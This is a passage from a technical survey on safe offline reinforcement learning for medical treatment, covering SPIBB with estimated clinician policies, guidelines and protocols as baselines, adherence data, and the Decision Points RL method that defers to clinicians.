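The repaired guarantee is still loose. Scholl and colleagues tested it on a 25-state game in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. The known baseline scored 29.5. With a million recorded steps, the guaranteed score was at least 21.5, but the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1. With a sharper inequality, that average was 35.4. The original SPIBB would need an N_min of about 1.8 million to give an equally weak guarantee.

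### Random problems and a helicopter

Simão and colleagues got more encouraging results from their experiments than from the theory. They first generated random problems with 50 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a goal. The baselines performed 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, so they were hard to improve on. The datasets had between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, and they repeated each setting 250,000 times.

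With few trajectories, the estimated baseline was slightly worse than the true one on average and much worse in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB with the estimated baseline had the same weakness on the smallest datasets. With about 100 or more trajectories, its worst runs were about as good as those with the true baseline.

On average, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate help more than they hurt. The new policy benefits when the estimate gives a good action too high a probability in some state, while the algorithm can often avoid states where the estimate does this for a bad action. In a grid world, however, SPIBB has done worse with an estimated baseline than with the true one.

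The theorem cannot explain these results. Even with 2,000 trajectories, its added loss is 0.78 before multiplying by the horizon, in problems where no policy's value exceeds 1. The algorithm's behaviour on these particular problems protected the baseline.

The second task was to fly a simulated helicopter from one corner of an area towards the opposite one, choosing among nine combinations of thrust. Flying too fast ends the episode with a reward of −1. Leaving the area earns between −1 and 10, depending on how close the helicopter is to the target corner. Position and velocity are continuous, so the baseline could not be estimated from exact counts. Simão and colleagues instead tried a neural network that predicts the action, and "pseudo-counts", in which similar past situations count in proportion to their similarity.

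They also ran two methods that need no baseline. RaMDP subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, and Double-DQN is a standard deep learning algorithm with no protection against sparse data. The true baseline's average score was 2.27. For each method, the table shows how often it beat that baseline and the score that 99% of its runs exceeded. Each figure comes from 1,000 datasets.

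| Method | Beat the baseline, 3,000 transitions | 99% of runs above | Beat the baseline, 10,000 transitions | 99% of runs above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural estimate, simply copied | 0.2% | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural estimate | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, pseudo-counts | 51.4% | 1.21 | 93.0% | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
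| Soft-SPIBB, neural estimate | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-counts | 78.5% | 1.51 | 98.0% | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −1.00 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB with a neural estimate beat the true baseline in 99.6% of runs, so not knowing the baseline policy made little difference. With 3,000 transitions, it fell short of the baseline in 24% of runs, compared with 1% when it was given the true baseline. Most of those shortfalls were small, as 90% of runs scored at least 2.12. But a hospital has only one dataset and could not tell from it whether the policy it learned was one of those that fell short.

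Average scores are a poor guide to safety. With 10,000 transitions, RaMDP averaged 3.16, higher than SPIBB with a neural estimate (2.97), but its worst runs scored very poorly.

A better estimate of the baseline did not always give a better final policy. With 10,000 transitions, using the pseudo-count estimate directly as the policy scored 1.26, compared with 1.88 for the neural network estimate. Yet Soft-SPIBB averaged 3.45 with pseudo-counts and 3.30 with the network. The algorithm could correct a poor baseline where it had enough data. However, the neural estimate was safer in Soft-SPIBB's worst runs.

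### What carries over to hospitals

In both experiments, the baseline chose its actions based on the same state that the algorithm was given. The helicopter's pilot was a program that used position and velocity, both of which were in the data. The theorem also assumes this, and if the assumption is false, the guarantee does not apply, however many patients are in the data.

For example, doctors A and B each stick to one habit over two decisions. Their actual practice saves 76.4% of their patients, but the pooled policy estimated by counting would save only 70%. With unlimited records, the theorem's added loss shrinks to zero, but this gap of 6.4 percentage points remains, so a policy that meets the theorem's safety guarantee could be that much worse than current care.

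The hospital would not find the problem by simulating the estimated baseline in its estimated MDP and comparing the simulated survival rate with the records. Both rates would be exactly 76.4%. This agreement is automatic when the policy and the transitions are both estimated from counts and there is no discounting, because simulated patients pass through each state as often as patients in the records do and have the recorded average outcomes. The rates would therefore match even if the states had no medical meaning.

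Adding the previous treatment to the state fixes this example, but doubles the number of pairs in the diuretic hospital and raises the added loss from 1.27 to 1.78. With 25 treatments, it would multiply the number of pairs by 25. The hospital has to choose between a state that omits some of the information the doctors used and one that is too detailed for the guarantee to be useful.

Week-long shifts, which make patients' trajectories dependent, also mean that the N in the formula is too high.

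The experiments also benefited from tuning N_min, which Simão and colleagues set to 7 in the random problems and to 1 or 3 in the helicopter task, based partly on earlier work and partly on their own search. They report stable performance over a wide range of settings, but a hospital could not check this by running the policy.

Even a perfect estimate of the doctors' policy reproduces their mistakes, and SPIBB falls back on that estimate where data are thin. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a "shield", which blocks actions that could lead to states marked as unsafe. They compute a range of plausible probabilities for every transition, assume the worst case within those ranges, and remove any action whose risk is then too high, even from the baseline. In their experiments, which all use the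 count-based estimate, the shield mostly improved both average and worst-case results on four simulated tasks, especially with little data.

The shield requires a list of unsafe states and a list of possible transitions. It is also very conservative about rare treatments. In the diuretic hospital, if any state could follow any other, the 95% ranges would be about ±6 percentage points for a pair with average data and ±35 for a pair with 50 records. For patients who are already critically ill, every option may look unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their random problems, where many actions carried some risk of ending in a trap and no policy may have been completely safe.

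### SPIBB on sepsis records

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, applied a version of Soft-SPIBB to 20,954 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 752 states and the usual 25 treatments. Their policy had to do at least as well as the doctors both on survival, scored from −100 to +100, and on a penalty of 10 points for each treatment that appeared fewer than 10 times in the data for the patient's state. The doctors' average penalty was 13.6 points, or roughly 1.4 rare treatments per patient.

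The method assumes a known baseline, and a footnote cites Simão and colleagues for the claim that an estimate is enough. Their theorem does not support that claim for a dataset of this size. Even if one counts all 20,954 patients and only one decision for each, the theorem allows an added loss of about 232 points on a scale 200 points wide.

The algorithm's guarantee is also weak at the settings that produce large gains. Satija and colleagues treated the budget ε as a parameter to tune. The table shows their estimates for policies optimized only for survival, next to the loss that the guarantee would allow over 18 decisions if the baseline were known.

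| Budget ε | Estimated survival score | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the doctors' policy) | 64.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 64.9 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 66.1 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 73.7 | 180 |
| 1 | 84.0 | more than the whole scale |
| No limit | 91.6 | more than the whole scale |

At every setting, the permitted loss is many times the estimated gain. Satija and colleagues also set δ to 1, which formally means no confidence. The effect of this choice is limited because δ enters the error bounds through a logarithm. The same policies would meet the 95% version with a budget at most about 13% larger.

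The most attractive policy, which gave equal weight to survival and to avoiding rare treatments, had an estimated survival score of 86.8 and a penalty of only 2.5. Its scores were identical to those with no limit on ε, so the SPIBB constraint had no effect. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same two rewards scored about as well on both measures. The improvement over the usual approach came from the penalty on rare treatments, which can be computed from counts alone, without the doctors' probabilities.

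The penalty made the advice more plausible. In 722 of the 750 patient states, the doctors' most common choice was to give no vasopressor. A policy trained on survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, at high doses about half of the time. With the penalty, the number fell to 93. The recommended treatments also had more evidence behind them, with an average of 61 past uses in the state concerned, compared with 5 without the penalty.

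Deleting rare treatments from the data, a common alternative to the penalty, can produce a policy worse than the doctors'. When Satija and colleagues removed all pairs with fewer than 100 records, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy with an estimated score of 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the doctors on the same test patients. Using the penalty at the same threshold gave 86.8.

They also adapted the importance-weighting method of Thomas and colleagues. With survival as the only objective, it scored 65.95, exactly the doctors' score on one of the test sets, with a standard deviation of zero. Most likely, no candidate policy passed the method's test, so it returned the doctors' policy unchanged.

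All these scores come from doubly robust estimators, whose weights again depend on the doctors' treatment probabilities. Satija and colleagues call the scores a proxy for real performance and warn against reading them as a claim that the policies are ready for use in intensive care. They also suggest extending the method to data from several unknown policies of differing quality, which describes the MIMIC-III records they used fairly well.

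## Guidelines and protocols as substitutes for the missing policy

Charts do not record doctors' treatment probabilities, but hospitals have written guidelines for how doctors should treat patients. A researcher who uses a guideline as the baseline does not have to estimate it, which removes the loss that Simão and colleagues' theorem adds for an estimated baseline. However, doctors often depart from guidelines, so a new policy that is safe compared with a guideline can still be worse than the care patients get now.

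A strict protocol fixes the treatment for each situation. For example, a heparin table shows how much to change the infusion of this blood thinner for each range of clotting test results. Insulin tables do the same for blood glucose, and some ventilator tables pair each oxygen concentration with a pressure setting. Such a protocol is already a policy, because it gives one treatment a probability of 1 in every state it covers.

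A guideline leaves room for judgement. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 adult guideline, the main international guidance on sepsis, contains 129 statements. The panel "recommends" some treatments, "suggests" others more weakly, and rates how certain the evidence is.

An order set (a ready-made bundle of orders) supplies default doses but does not determine which patients should get them, so it is not a policy.

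### From a guideline to probabilities

To turn a guideline into a policy, an analyst first has to decide which patients it covers. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours for patients with septic shock or with poor blood flow caused by sepsis. The analyst has to define these conditions with recorded variables, such as blood pressure and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). The definitions should use only what doctors knew at the time. If they used diagnoses entered at discharge, the rule would apply to patients whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis.

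A patient who weighs 70 kg should get at least 2,100 mL of fluid. For patients with a body mass index above 30, doctors may use ideal instead of actual weight, so the minimum for someone who weighs 120 kg but has an ideal weight of 70 kg could be 3,600 or 2,100 mL. The three-hour limit also doesn't match four-hour time steps, because fluid given after three and a half hours would count as on time.

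The target for mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg, and the campaign considers a range of about 5 mmHg around it reasonable. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests 60–65 mmHg. A pressure of 63 is therefore on target for a 72-year-old. For a 50-year-old, it is below the target but within the tolerance, so a doctor could comply by either raising the vasopressor dose or leaving it unchanged.

The result is usually a set of permitted treatments in each state, not a probability for each. Neither "recommend" nor "suggest" comes with a number. An analyst could give all permitted treatments the same probability, but no doctor is likely to behave that way. Another option is to keep the doctors' own proportions among the permitted treatments:

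π_g(a | s) = π_b(a | s) / Σ π_b(a′ | s)

where π_g is the guideline policy and the sum runs over permitted treatments a′. If doctors choose a medium dose 30% of the time and a high dose 10%, and the guideline permits only these two, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. This is realistic, but it uses π_b, the policy that the guideline was supposed to replace.

The guideline gives no rule for some cases. If blood flow is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, the campaign suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. Much of the research on reinforcement learning for sepsis tries to improve this decision, for which the guideline provides no baseline. ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes the new guideline as part of a move from a fixed sequence of steps towards treatment adapted to each patient. This change may improve care, but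 it makes the guideline harder to encode.

Where evidence is insufficient, the panel sometimes reports its members' own practice. University of Michigan's *Surviving sepsis*, a summary of the guideline, notes that these statements are not formal recommendations. For methylene blue, a rescue drug for severe shock, 69% of panel members never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes do, 6% usually do and 1.5% almost always do. These figures describe how habits differ between doctors, so they can't be read as the probability that a particular patient will get the drug.

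Rules can also conflict. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues extracted rules for treating an overactive thyroid in *Construction of Guideline-Based Decision Tree for Medication Recommendation* (2020). One rule excludes the drug methimazole for patients with a history of thyroid crisis, a dangerous surge of thyroid hormones. Another requires methimazole for patients up to 18 with Graves' disease, a common cause of an overactive thyroid. Both rules apply to a 16-year-old with Graves' disease and a past thyroid crisis, so no treatment satisfies both. An analyst has to decide which rule takes priority, ideally with a doctor.

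Guidelines and quality measures can also disagree with each other. SEP-1, a quality measure that US hospitals must report, requires 30 mL/kg of fluid for septic patients with low blood pressure or a lactate level of at least 4 mmol/L. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline only suggests this volume, based on low-certainty evidence, and advises doctors to consider the individual patient. A doctor who gives less fluid to a patient with heart failure may fail SEP-1 while still following the guideline.

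Finally, the analyst has to choose which version of a guideline to use. The version in force when the doctors made their decisions helps explain the records, while the current one is the sensible baseline for a new policy. For MIMIC-III, whose records end in 2012, the two are many years apart.

### The guideline as the baseline to beat

*Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (Garcia, Steimle and colleagues) compares computed treatment plans for high blood pressure with the 2017 US guideline. Under the guideline, people with a systolic pressure of 130–139 or a diastolic pressure of 80–89 get drugs if their ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke exceeds 10%. People with higher pressures get drugs until their pressure is under control.

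The guideline specifies only how many drugs a patient should take, while the model had 196 possible combinations. For each patient, Garcia and colleagues chose the combination with the recommended number of drugs that gave the best outcome in their model. This is a good baseline because it makes the guideline as hard to beat as its wording allows.

Over ten years, the best plan gained 3,262 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) per 100,000 people compared with the guideline, or about 12 days per person. Most of the gain came from people with mildly raised blood pressure, whom the guideline often leaves untreated. All of these figures come from a simulation based on published estimates of risks and drug effects, so they don't require π_b, but they are only as reliable as the simulation.

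In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticise guidelines for "one-size-fits-all" advice and compare their policy with a benchmark they call "one-size-fits-all". This benchmark is not a guideline. It always picks the combination of settings that was most common in the records, so beating it does not show whether the policy would beat a guideline.

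A formal guarantee against a guideline is possible. Most guarantees of safe improvement, including SPIBB's, protect only the policy that produced the data. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved one for any stated reference policy, whether or not it produced the data. Their algorithm, ARMOR, considers every model of the environment, from a chosen class, that fits the records nearly as well as the best one. It then looks for the policy

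π̂ = argmax over π of min over M of [ V_M(π) − V_M(π_g) ]

where V_M is a policy's value in model M and π_g is the reference policy, here the guideline. For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the model in which it does worst compared with the guideline, and it chooses the candidate for which this worst case is best.

The guideline scores zero against itself in every model, so the chosen policy scores at least zero in its worst case. If the true model is among them, the chosen policy is at least as good as the guideline in reality. When the range of models is wide enough, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ and with ζ = 0.

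Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The data come from a policy that always moves left and gets a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy always moves right and gets a reward of 1. The data don't show what happens on the right. In some models that fit the data, moving right gives a high reward, so the only way to be sure of doing no worse than the reference policy is to copy it.

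ARMOR does not need the doctors' treatment probabilities, because a model's fit depends only on what happened to patients after each treatment. But the guideline has to specify a treatment for every state, so any gaps in it must be filled. The class of models also has to contain the true one, a condition that fails if doctors acted on something outside the recorded state. The practical version of ARMOR solves the problem only approximately, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on standard simulated tasks, not on patients.

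Returning the guideline unchanged would also satisfy this guarantee. A second theorem puts an upper limit on the loss against any other policy, including the doctors', but that limit reaches zero only with unlimited data. The limit also grows as the guideline's treatments become rarer in the records, and a hospital could not compute it because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified.

### Rules as structure for the estimated policy

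A guideline can help to estimate the doctors' policy instead of replacing it. Zhao and colleagues built a decision tree for thyroid drugs from 83,360 records from 90 Chinese institutions. They made the tree much more likely to split patients on features that the guideline rules mention, such as heart disease. They built the upper part of the tree from records in which the prescription agreed with the rules, then extended it with records that no rule covered. Each leaf lists the most common prescriptions with their shares, much as a behaviour policy would.

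The upper part, however, is a flawed estimate of the doctors' policy. Zhao and colleagues left prescriptions that broke a rule out of the training data and used them for testing, so the tree gives departures from the rules too little probability. A patient whose doctor broke a rule would therefore get too large an importance weight. This does no harm in the tool they were building, which recommends drugs. Also, only 4,246 records, about 5%, met the conditions of any rule.

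A simpler method treats the guideline as a prior expectation. Suppose doctors followed the guideline in one of the three decisions recorded for a state. Counting alone gives an adherence estimate of 33%. An analyst who expects 80% adherence, and gives that expectation the weight of ten decisions, gets (8 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 69%.

This makes the estimate more stable but gives no formal guarantee. In states with few records, the result depends mostly on the expectation. If doctors depart from guidelines more often for unusual patients, the expectation is most likely to be wrong in those same states.

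### Limits on what a policy may recommend

A guideline can also rule treatments out. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) learned a policy for type 2 diabetes from 1.3 million outpatient visits in Singapore. Four rules forbid starting certain drugs, for example metformin in patients with very poor kidney function, or sulphonylureas in patients over 70. The final policy picks the permitted treatment with the highest estimated Q-value.

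Such a filter gives an exact guarantee that the policy will never recommend a forbidden treatment. The guarantee requires neither π_b nor a large dataset, but it covers treatments, not outcomes. It also depends on how the analyst writes the rules. Nambiar and colleagues treat starting metformin and increasing the dose of current drugs as different actions and forbid only the first, so their filter would allow a policy to raise the metformin dose of a patient with failing kidneys.

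They also give a loose bound on how much the filter can lower the total reward. The bound is the gap between the unfiltered policy and the best possible one, plus a term for how often the unfiltered policy breaks a rule. The reward for a visit lies between −6 and 1. If the discount factor is 0.99 and a patient has ten visits, each with a 1% chance of a violation, the second term is 7 × 100 × 0.1 = 70. The total reward over ten visits can't vary by more than that anyway.

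den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, applied a filter to ventilator settings in two ways. One applies it to the finished policy. The other applies it during learning, so that estimates of future outcomes no longer assume that forbidden settings will be available later. Both versions chose safe settings more often than the doctors had, at little cost in estimated reward. An extra reward for keeping patients in the conditions that the guideline aims for had no benefit.

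Estimated mortality was lower under the learned policies than under the doctors' decisions, but the estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation, which can greatly overestimate a policy's return. Few patients received treatment that matched the learned policies, so the effective sample size was low.

*Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that selects candidate drugs using guidelines and expert experience, then ranks them with a learned model. Doctors' blood glucose prescriptions matched its advice at 43.3% of visits. Glucose control was better after those visits, even with adjustment for recorded differences between patients. But patients who are easy to treat may both do well and get standard prescriptions, so the association is weak evidence that the advice helps.

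Limits can also apply to a patient's condition. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) learned a sepsis policy with medical safety limits and a second constraint that keeps it close to recorded states and treatments. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, the policy probably stays within the region that the data cover, and its estimated value and safety costs are close to the true ones. The safety limits apply to the expected total over a patient's stay, so individual patients may exceed them. The theorems do not show that the policy is at least as good as the doctors, so they do not guarantee the estimated 78% reduction in mortality on MIMIC-III. That estimate is also hard to believe, because large trials of fluid strategies in sepsis have found little difference.

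### The guideline as the fallback

SPIBB copies the doctors' estimated policy where data are thin, but it could copy a guideline instead. In a state with no records, this would clearly be better than choosing a treatment at random, which is Simão and colleagues' default. However, SPIBB's proof assumes that the records came from the policy being copied, so using a guideline gives up the formal guarantee. Satija and colleagues used the estimated doctors' policy as the fallback in their sepsis study.

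In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) developed a method that keeps a safety guarantee by falling back on an existing written rule when necessary. The method is for fixed rules, and they mention a score for allocating liver transplants as a medical example. They considered every model of outcomes, within a chosen class, that was consistent with the data, and looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across those models. The data include outcomes under the existing rule, so the method can always return to it if no change is safe enough.

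They applied this to a score that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. The method flagged fewer people as dangerous when they gave a new violent offence a fairly low weight, and kept the existing rule when they gave it a high weight. It also kept the existing recommendations on bail, because the data from 1,891 cases were too noisy to justify a change. The guarantee depends on the chosen class of models, as ARMOR's does.

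A medical guideline is less dependable as a fallback because rare and complicated patients are also the ones whose treatment it is most likely to leave to the doctor.

### How often doctors follow the rules

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, studied 590 patients who came to the emergency departments of four American teaching hospitals with sepsis between 2019 and 2022. Clinicians reviewed each chart in detail. The SEP-1 measure requires a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours. Some patients also need fluids and a repeat lactate test, and patients in shock may need vasopressors and a second examination. If any required step is missed, the patient's care fails the whole measure.

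| Rule | Setting | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, all steps | Four teaching hospitals (Rhee and colleagues) | 56.8% of patients |
| SEP-1, all steps | US hospitals, average (Nguyen and colleagues) | about 49% |
| Do not start a contraindicated diabetes drug | Singapore outpatients (Nambiar and colleagues) | 98.1–100% of visits, depending on the rule |
| Intensify diabetes treatment if average blood glucose is above target | Singapore outpatients (Nambiar and colleagues) | 40.3% of visits |

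In these studies, doctors followed prohibitions much more consistently than instructions to do something, partly because prohibitions are easy to follow. The most common decision in the Singapore data was to change nothing, which breaks none of the four rules. Near-perfect adherence to a prohibition therefore does little to identify the behaviour policy. Knowing that a doctor will not start metformin, for example, rules out only one of the 13 possible actions.

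The SEP-1 figures, on the other hand, make doctors look less consistent than they are. If a patient needs five steps and doctors complete each one 89% of the time, independently, only 56% of patients get all five. Of the 255 patients whose care failed the measure, 79 failed first because they did not get enough fluid in time and 42 because antibiotics were late, but for 50 the missing step was the repeat lactate test, which is not a treatment. For reinforcement learning, one would need the adherence rate for each treatment decision among the patients to whom the rule applies.

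Doctors depart from guidelines for various reasons. Patients whose care failed SEP-1 more often had confusion or other mental impairment, needed a bedside procedure, or had an acute illness besides the infection. They were also less likely to have had fever or chills, so in some cases the doctor may have recognised sepsis too late rather than decided against the protocol. For diabetes, the reasons Nambiar and colleagues mention include patients' preferences, short consultations and limited experience.

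Making the protocol easier to follow may not raise compliance enough. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community hospital that wanted to raise compliance from 57% to at least 69%. The hospital introduced a sepsis order set and then monthly education sheets for junior doctors. Neither brought compliance up to the target, and the hospital then required a paper form.

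### What 80% adherence leaves open

Suppose the diuretic hospital has a strict protocol for the drug, and its doctors follow it in 80% of decisions, independently from day to day. Then the treatment of about 17% of patients, or 5,000, matches the protocol on all eight days, as in the earlier example with 80% agreement, and each of these patients has a weight of about 6. If the recorded state contains everything relevant and 90% of patients would survive under the protocol, the reweighted estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, six times the margin for the doctors' own survival rate.

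Without that assumption, the records reveal much less. Let m be the survival rate among the patients whose treatment followed the protocol throughout, and x the rate that the other patients would have had under the protocol. Then

V(protocol) = 0.17m + 0.83x

The hospital can observe m but not x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If m is 90%, survival under the protocol could be between 15% and 98%, compared with 85% in actual practice. In the most extreme case, every patient whose doctor departed from the protocol survived but would have died under it. Survival under the protocol would then be 83 percentage points lower than in actual practice.

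Nobody would believe such an extreme for a diuretic, and assumptions about how strongly unrecorded factors can matter narrow the range. But some such assumption is necessary before a guarantee against the protocol says anything about the doctors. If a new policy loses at most ζ compared with the protocol, and the protocol loses at most D compared with actual practice, then

V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ − D

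Suppose strict use of the protocol would save 80% of patients and the doctors save 85%. A policy that saves 81% meets the guarantee against the protocol even with ζ = 0, but four more patients in every hundred would die under it than under current care.

Average adherence alone does not determine D. If doctors followed the protocol completely for 80% of patients and never for the rest, adherence would still be 80%, but the largest possible gap would fall from 83 to 20 points. A hospital should therefore report how many patients doctors treated according to the protocol throughout, as well as how many decisions agreed with it.

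### When sicker patients get different treatment

If doctors depart from a protocol mainly for sicker patients, the protocol will look better than it is. In Rhee and colleagues' study, 11.9% of patients whose care met SEP-1 died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of those whose care did not. The reported odds ratio for death was 0.60, but the raw counts give 0.71, so the published figure probably allows for differences between the four hospitals. However, patients whose care failed the measure were also more often in septic shock (42% versus 32%).

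Rhee and colleagues adjusted for these differences in stages, adding more factors each time. The odds ratio rose to 0.71 after adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar background factors, and stayed there when they added the source of infection. Adding severity of illness raised it to 0.86. Finally, adding details that clinicians had found by reading the charts, such as mental impairment and bedside procedures, raised it to 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.91). The interval is too wide to show that the measure is useless, but the study does show that an apparent benefit can disappear after adjustment for details that are usually missing from a database's structured fields.

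The same bias can occur in the diuretic hospital even if the protocol has no effect. Suppose half of the patients have a severe form of the illness, but the chart does not record which ones. Survival is 95% in mild cases and 75% in severe ones, whatever the treatment, and doctors follow the protocol in 86% of decisions for mild cases and 74% for severe ones. Average adherence is still 80%. Among patients treated by the protocol throughout, 77% are mild cases and 90% survive, compared with 85% of all patients, so the protocol appears to save five more patients in every hundred. Importance weights based on the 80% do not correct this, because they are the same for mild and severe cases.

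### Strict protocols make records less informative

Higher adherence narrows the gap between the protocol and actual practice, but it leaves fewer records of decisions that depart from the protocol. The last column of this table gives the number of patients in the diuretic hospital whose doctors departed from the protocol on the first day and followed it on the other seven. These are the patients whose records could show whether a different decision on the first day would be better.

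| Daily adherence | Patients treated by the protocol throughout | Largest possible gap between protocol and practice | Patients with a departure on day one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 83 points | 1,248 |
| 95% | 66% | 34 points | 1,039 |
| 99% | 92% | 8 points | 277 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.8 points | 30 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 99.9% adherence, the protocol is an almost perfect substitute for the behaviour policy. But the 30 patients whose first-day treatment departed from the protocol are spread over up to 60 states, and their doctors probably had unusual reasons for the change.

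If doctors always follow the protocol, importance weighting cannot evaluate any alternative, because the doctors' probability of choosing it is zero. The hospital could then guarantee safety only by keeping the protocol or by assuming something about patients that is not in its records, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do. For example, it might assume that a drug's benefit changes gradually with blood pressure, so that patients just above a treatment threshold would benefit about as much as those just below it.

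Differences between hospitals' protocols can help. If one hospital starts a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 65 mmHg and another when it is below 60, patients at 62 get the drug in the first but not the second, even though each hospital follows its own rule exactly. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) proves that such data can be used to learn new thresholds that do no worse than the existing ones on average, apart from an error that shrinks as data accumulate. The error generally shrinks more slowly than in standard settings, because the data do not fully determine the outcomes. The method also requires assumptions about how patients in the two hospitals differ.

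### Why use a written baseline at all

People can read a written baseline, so an ethics committee can check the dose thresholds in a guideline policy and object to one of them. The committee can do little with a neural network's estimate that the doctors' probability of giving fluid is 43%. Two hospitals can also use the same written baseline, whereas their estimated policies would differ with their patients, doctors and software.

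Guidelines can also keep outdated practices out of the baseline. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends against using starches for fluid resuscitation, based on evidence it rates as high certainty. If old records contain starch infusions, a policy estimated from them will give starch with some probability, and SPIBB may copy that probability.

Following a guideline is not the same as treating a patient well. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train language models to set out their medical reasoning as the steps of a guideline, so that doctors can check each step. The training improved both accuracy and adherence to guidelines, but the two behaved as separate objectives. In sepsis, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign itself rates the evidence for its initial 30 mL/kg of fluid as low quality.

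A hospital can require the lower bound on a new policy's value to exceed both the estimated value of the guideline and the survival rate that the doctors achieved. The doctors' survival rate comes directly from the records, but calculating the lower bound still requires the doctors' treatment probabilities or a model of outcomes, and the written guideline provides neither.

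## Changing few decisions and leaving the rest to the clinician

SPIBB needs the doctors' probabilities because its policy has to choose a treatment for every patient, including those whose condition is rare in the records. A system that only advises doctors can withhold advice for such patients. Their doctors then decide as usual, and nobody needs to know the probabilities behind those decisions. Deferring also avoids rarely chosen treatments. Tumay and colleagues point out that these are the treatments for which importance weights can be largest and estimates of π_b are least accurate.

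*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identified the few situations in which clinicians make very different treatment choices, and made recommendations only for those. Disagreement helps because it leaves records of more than one treatment. *Where do doctors disagree?* (Brown, Raval and colleagues) found that regions of disagreement about vasopressor treatment stay stable across various design choices. This stability is encouraging, since most of Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis recommendations changed when they repeated the clustering, but it doesn't show which doctors are right.

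### How Decision Points RL works

Sharma, Benac and colleagues developed an algorithm of this kind with a safety guarantee, Decision Points RL (DPRL), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. It starts with two averages of recorded outcomes. V̂(s) is the average return of all patients who reached state s, and Q̂(s, a) is the average return of those who received treatment a there. The algorithm may recommend a treatment only if

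n(s, a) ≥ N_min and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the records contain treatment a in state s. The treatment must be common enough to judge, and its results must be at least as good as those of average practice in that state. A state with at least one such treatment is a decision point. In all other states the output is DEFER.

In the earlier state with 10,000 records, doctors gave no drug 5,000 times, a low dose 3,000 times, a medium dose 1,500 times and a high dose 500 times. Suppose survival was 80%, 86%, 84% and 90% in that order, which averages 82.9%. With N_min at 1,000, the low and medium doses qualify because both have above-average survival and enough records. The high dose has the best survival but too few records. SPIBB would keep giving it to 5% of patients and would need to know that percentage, while DPRL would never recommend it. If survival with the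 low and medium doses had been 79%, only the high dose would be above average, and DPRL would defer to the clinician.

The algorithm still has to choose between the low and the medium dose, and the better choice may depend on what happens later. DPRL therefore builds a smaller decision process containing only the decision points. If a patient received a low dose at one decision point on day 1 and reached the next on day 4, DPRL counts this as one three-day transition. P̃(s′ | s, a) is the share of transitions from s after action a that led to decision point s′, R̃(s, a) is the average reward collected on the way, and γ̃ is a discount factor that accounts for the days in between. These averages already reflect the doctors' choices on days 2 and 3, so the algorithm doesn't need the probabilities of those choices.

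It then repeatedly picks, at each decision point, the permitted treatment with the highest

R̃(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) γ̃(s, a, s′) V(s′)

and recalculates V for the resulting policy until the choices stop changing. If survival is the only reward, the end of the stay has to count as a decision point too, or the reward would drop out of the calculation.

Deferring avoids one problem with SPIBB's estimated baseline. In the example of doctors A and B, who each stick to one habit over two decisions, 76.4% of patients survive under actual practice, but only 70% would under the pooled policy. With enough records, DPRL would defer here because Q̂ is 73.9% for both treatments, below the average of 76.4%. Q̂ is this low because it includes every patient who received the treatment at either decision, so patients who switched treatments count toward both. A and B would carry on as before, and survival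 would stay at 76.4%.

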